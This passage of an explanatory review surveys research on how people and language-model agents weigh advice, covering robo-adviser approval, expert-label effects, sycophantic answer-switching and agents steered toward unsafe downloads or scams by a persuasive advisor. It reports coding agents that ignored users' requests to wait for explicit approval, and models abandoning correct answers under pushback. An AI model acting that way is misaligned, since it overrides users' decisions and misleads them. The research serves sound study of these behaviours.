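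Keeping the final say lowered the average client's returns only slightly compared with automatic rebalancing. The paper gives two figures for the difference, 0.025% and 0.054% a year. The effect on individuals varied much more, with some clients losing several percentage points a year and others gaining. A low average cost makes sense here because a portfolio drifts slowly and a client can correct it the next month, so the finding is weak evidence about approving a command that deletes files.

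This record also comes partly from a seller, since Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager whose accounts supplied the data. Bianchi and Brière say they have no material interest in the results. The clients were also a select group, since only about 8% of the employees who began signing up subscribed.

Other robo-advisers ask for approval only at the start. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) studies an American service whose clients first discuss a plan with a human adviser, who may adjust it. Once clients accept the plan, the service trades automatically and checks the portfolio every quarter. Clients can judge the overall plan, as Claude Code users can, but they don't approve each trade.

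Giving people more information doesn't necessarily change how they respond. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomized trial with clients of a leading French robo-adviser. Some clients saw charts explaining the reasons for their recommended risk level and portfolio, while others saw only the recommendation. The explanations didn't increase acceptance, though they were widely expected to. They could still have helped clients tell a suitable recommendation from an unsuitable one, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure.

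## Experiments in which the AI is the judge and receives the advice

When users interrupt an agent to point out a mistake, they usually leave the next decision to the agent. The user is the advisor and the agent is the judge, so researchers can measure the agent's weight of advice. Suppose an agent plans to list a user's bicycle at 500 euros, and the user mentions that similar ones sell for 400. If the agent then lists it at 470, it has moved 30 of the 100 euros toward the user's figure, so its weight of advice is 0.3.

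A first estimate is easier to get from an agent than from a person. A researcher can run the same model with and without the advice, and no memory carries over between the runs. People remember a price they have named, and the calorie experiments suggest that people form an opinion even when nobody asks for one.

### Advice and instructions

An agent selling a bicycle may weigh the advice "Similar ones sell for 400" against the listings it has found, but it is meant to follow the instruction "List it at 400" even if it could get more. It may object first, but listing the bicycle at 470 anyway would be disobedience rather than a compromise. If it lists at 400, the weight of 1 means only that it obeyed.

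Users often leave it unclear whether a correction is advice or an instruction ("Isn't 500 a bit much?"), so records of corrections contain both. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes agents that ignored requests, such as marking tasks as done only after explicit approval, even after repeated pushback. The agents were supposed to follow these requests, not weigh them as advice, so ignoring them wasn't egocentric discounting, though it may look like it.

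Experimenters can word a message to show that it is advice and not an instruction, for example by calling it a "suggestion". A model trained to follow instructions may still treat a suggestion as an instruction, which could explain several of the results below.

### Whose advice counts

In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had ChatGPT-4 combine two numerical predictions, each labeled as coming from a human, a machine learning model or an unknown source. Before each round, the model saw the previous correct answer and how well both sources had done. The researchers measured the weight the model gave each source by how close its final answer was to that source's prediction. If a person predicts 400, an algorithm predicts 500 and the model answers 430, the person's weight is 70% and the algorithm's is 30%. The model never gave its own estimate first, so the experiment measures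 how it weighted two advisors but not how far advice would move it from its own view.

The label "human" lowered a source's weight by 1.5 percentage points when both sources made large errors, and by 1.2 when both made small ones. The label "machine learning" had no significant effect. The paper calls this human aversion, but if the two sources predicted 400 and 500 euros, the label would change the price by about 1.50 euros. The paper also concludes that the model penalized human errors more severely than algorithmic ones, but its regression doesn't support this. Each extra unit of error lowered a human source's weight by 0.289 points and an algorithm's by 0.301.

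The word "expert" affects whether models follow advice much more than the word "human" does. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The prompt said that one to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine advisors agreed on it.

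| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models. The judging models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong without advice, so on those questions the nine language models added only about 5 percentage points of error and the experts added about 25.

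When one expert and one language model gave conflicting advice, the models receiving it changed the answer they had given without advice in only 7% to 13% of cases. But 81% to 95% of those changes were toward the expert's answer. When the advisers were a friend and a language model, most changes were toward the language model's answer.

Deferring to the experts wasn't necessarily a mistake, because nothing in the prompt showed that they were no more accurate than chance. People in advice experiments also rely on a description of the adviser when they have little other information.

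### What models say about trust, and how they bet

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested whether a model's stated trust in algorithms matches its choices. In mid-2024 they had eight models rate, from 1 to 100, how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks. Every model rated the expert higher, by 5 to 31 points on average.

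The models then saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and bet $100 on one of the two for the next case. One source had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert was the better source in half the trials, yet on two of the six tasks the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time. The models had to choose before seeing the next prediction, so they were delegating rather than taking advice.

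In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The average gap in trust ratings had almost disappeared, and only GPT-5 showed a significant gap, in favor of the algorithm. The newer models usually bet on the more accurate source, and their remaining preference for algorithms was no longer quite significant (p = .06). The original contradiction had lasted about eighteen months, so results from old models don't reliably predict how new ones will behave.

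### Keeping an answer and giving it up

The closest match to a standard advice experiment is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and University College London. The researchers asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then told the model what another language model had supposedly answered and how accurate that other model was, from 50% to 100%, and asked for a final answer. They sometimes left the model's first answer visible and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

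Gemma 3 12B, the main model, changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see that answer, but in only 13.1% when it could. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. In a test with very easy questions, the experimenters replaced its right answer with a wrong one, and it changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it saw.

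When the model couldn't see its first answer, it also overreacted to contradiction. With only two options, a judge should switch when the advisor's answer is more likely to be right than the judge's first answer. Kumaran and colleagues calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each option, and found the confidence level at which it switched half the time.

| Stated accuracy of the advisor | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched half the time at a confidence of |
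| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When an advisor who was right 50% of the time on two-option questions disagreed with the model, the model gave up about half of the answers it was 77% sure of. Such an advisor is no better than a coin toss, so the advice should have had no effect.

On average, opposing advice changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it 1.1 times as much as it should have. If a model is 80% sure and an advisor with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 63%, and it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to about 37%, so it would switch to the advisor's answer.

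Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence, which partly offset the overreaction. After opposing advice, its confidence was on average 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. An agent can usually see what it has already done, so the visible condition probably predicts its behavior better.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept an answer more often when they could see it. GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice as well, but the experimenters couldn't test this in o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities. All these models are now well out of date.

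### Repeats on models from late 2026

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tested nine models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5. Each model read a passage from medicine, science or law and answered a yes-or-no question about it. Another assistant, which the prompt sometimes described as a specialist, then gave the opposite answer without explanation.

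After a specialist disagreed, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points and Grok 4.5's by 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely changed its answer and was the only one of the nine models whose accuracy did not fall. Newer models still abandon correct answers when they are contradicted without a reason, but some do so much less often than others.

The models responded to information about the specialist's quality, as people do. GPT-5.6 Terra reversed 9.2% of its answers when the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong, 13.6% when the prompt gave only the plain description, and 15.2% when it said the specialist had a good track record. For Grok 4.5, the figures were 4%, 8% and 12%.

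Tang and Lin also derive a rule for when changing answers pays. If a share *a* of first answers is right, reconsidering raises accuracy only if

share of wrong answers changed / share of right answers changed > a / (1 − a)

If a model initially gets 90% of answers right, it must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one for advice to raise its accuracy. In one test, where the specialist also gave an argument, GPT-4o mini initially got 91.8% of answers right. It then changed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points.

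This doesn't mean that users who correct an agent usually make it less accurate, because the assistant in the experiment disagreed with every answer. It was therefore wrong whenever the model was right, and GPT-4o mini was right more than 90% of the time. Real users tend to object when something looks wrong to them. If half the answers they objected to were wrong, and GPT-4o mini changed its answers at the same rates as in the experiment, its accuracy on those answers would rise by about 21 percentage points.

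The same rates can be used to compare GPT-4o mini roughly with people who receive AI advice. The model's discrimination score would be about 1.1, compared with 0.43 for people in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, and its reluctance score would be about 0.03, compared with 0.63. The model was better at telling good advice from bad and had almost no general reluctance to follow advice. However, it made only about 20 errors to begin with, and its questions came with a passage that contained the answer.

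How often a model changes its answer is not the same measure as weight of advice, though. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may change fewer answers only because it favored its original answers more strongly. The wording of a user's pushback also matters. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed pushback about 760,000 times on eleven frontier models. The models that gave way most when a user asserted the opposite answer were not generally the ones that gave way most when a user only expressed doubt.

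### Using advice that the model has judged wrong

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's own view still counts after it hears a proposed answer. They tested twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. In one of their examples, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the right answer is 127. They describe the result in terms of log odds:

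final log odds = w × initial log odds + effect of the proposed answer

A perfectly rational judge would have a *w* of 1, giving the initial odds full weight. In the nine models that did the main arithmetic test, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model with a *w* of 0.4 starts out favoring 127 over 137 by 20 to 1, those odds count as only about 3.3 to 1 once the calculator has reported 137. The models gave their initial view more weight when the same number came from a user than from a tool.

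On some logic problems, models adopted a proposed wrong answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem, even though they had correctly rejected it when asked to check it. People in advice experiments rarely do anything so extreme, though someone who defers to a confident colleague against their own judgment comes close.

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, looked for the same gap in agents that act. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal among listings that included a scam, or choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an outside advisor with information about the best choice, and tried to steer the agent either toward that choice or away from it. The agent received GPT-5's messages as suggestions.

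Without advice, each model succeeded in about 67% to 74% of tasks. Good advice raised success by 19.9 percentage points on average, and harmful advice lowered it by 40.6. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed its answers in Tang and Lin's test, but here harmful advice lowered its success by 75 points on the website task and 10 on the code task. A model can therefore resist bare contradiction and still take a bad action when a persuasive advisor recommends it. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only 24 tasks in total.

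When the experimenters asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), harmful advice averaged −0.47 and good advice 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents could evaluate advice but trusted the advisor too readily. The averages alone don't show this, since agents may have followed harmful advice mainly when they rated it too highly.

They also built a system that combines these ratings with the choice the agent would make without advice. It recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to harmful advice, but lost 17.2 of the 19.9 points gained from good advice. This is close to the result of ignoring the advisor, because the system's settings require a high rating before the agent follows advice over its own choice. In a task with a single decision, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time alone would do so only if it rated the advised action above about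 0.89.

Simply warning the agents that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 points and lost 15.6. Similarly, a warning about one advisor made Jaquiery's participants give less weight even to advice they considered honest.

### How far the likeness to people goes

Models and people both favor an answer because it is their own. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer it was shown came from another language model, Gemma changed that answer about as often (33.2% of the time) as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). Soll and Mannes found a similar reaction in people when they swapped the labels on participants' estimates.

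But people usually move too little toward advice that contradicts them, whereas these models often move too far. The explanations for why people discount advice don't transfer easily to models either. Yaniv attributed discounting to people seeing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. But the answer Gemma could see was a single letter without reasons, and the model had the same knowledge of geography whether or not it saw that letter. Suspicion of other people's motives doesn't fit either, because Robinson's agents readily followed a stranger. And as Bajaj and Tiganj note, a model in an experiment has no embarrassment or social approval to worry about.

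Kumaran and colleagues think that models keep their own answer when it is visible because of a drive to stay consistent with themselves. Their test supports this, since Gemma stopped favoring the answer once they attributed it to another model. They also suggest that training on human preferences makes models defer too much to objections. They didn't test this, but they propose comparing models with and without such training.

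Similar behavior can also have different causes. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Llama 3.3 70B agents with 764 people in a game where partners jointly chose how much risk to take. Both people and agents moved toward their partners. People also adjusted to what their partner had just done, but the agents showed no detectable sign of this. This difference would not have been visible in an average measure of compromise.

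### Correcting an agent

These experiments can help predict what an agent will do when a user corrects it. Specific feedback generally helps. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed problems in its answers 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model did so 53% of the time with feedback and 26% without it. But in *Feedback Friction* (2025), models often failed to reach the correct answer even after repeated feedback from a model that had it.

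An agent may also change more than the user intended. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tested ten models by withdrawing one of the reasons for an answer and found that they often dropped answers that the remaining reasons still supported. For example, if a seller says "ignore what I said about the new tires," the agent may lower a price that the other listings fully justify. A user who wants only one thing changed would do well to say what should stay the same.

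Developers can't solve the problem just by making models more stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to give up right answers under empty pushback can make it worse at correcting wrong answers in response to evidence.

How an agent weighs advice doesn't show whether people will trust it, since no person in these experiments had to decide whether to rely on the agent. People might not delegate more to an agent that accepts corrections, even though Dietvorst's participants chose a forecasting model more often when they could adjust its forecasts. If an agent asks 500 euros for an item and lowers the price after every doubtful remark, the seller might reasonably wonder whether the agent had a good reason for the original price.
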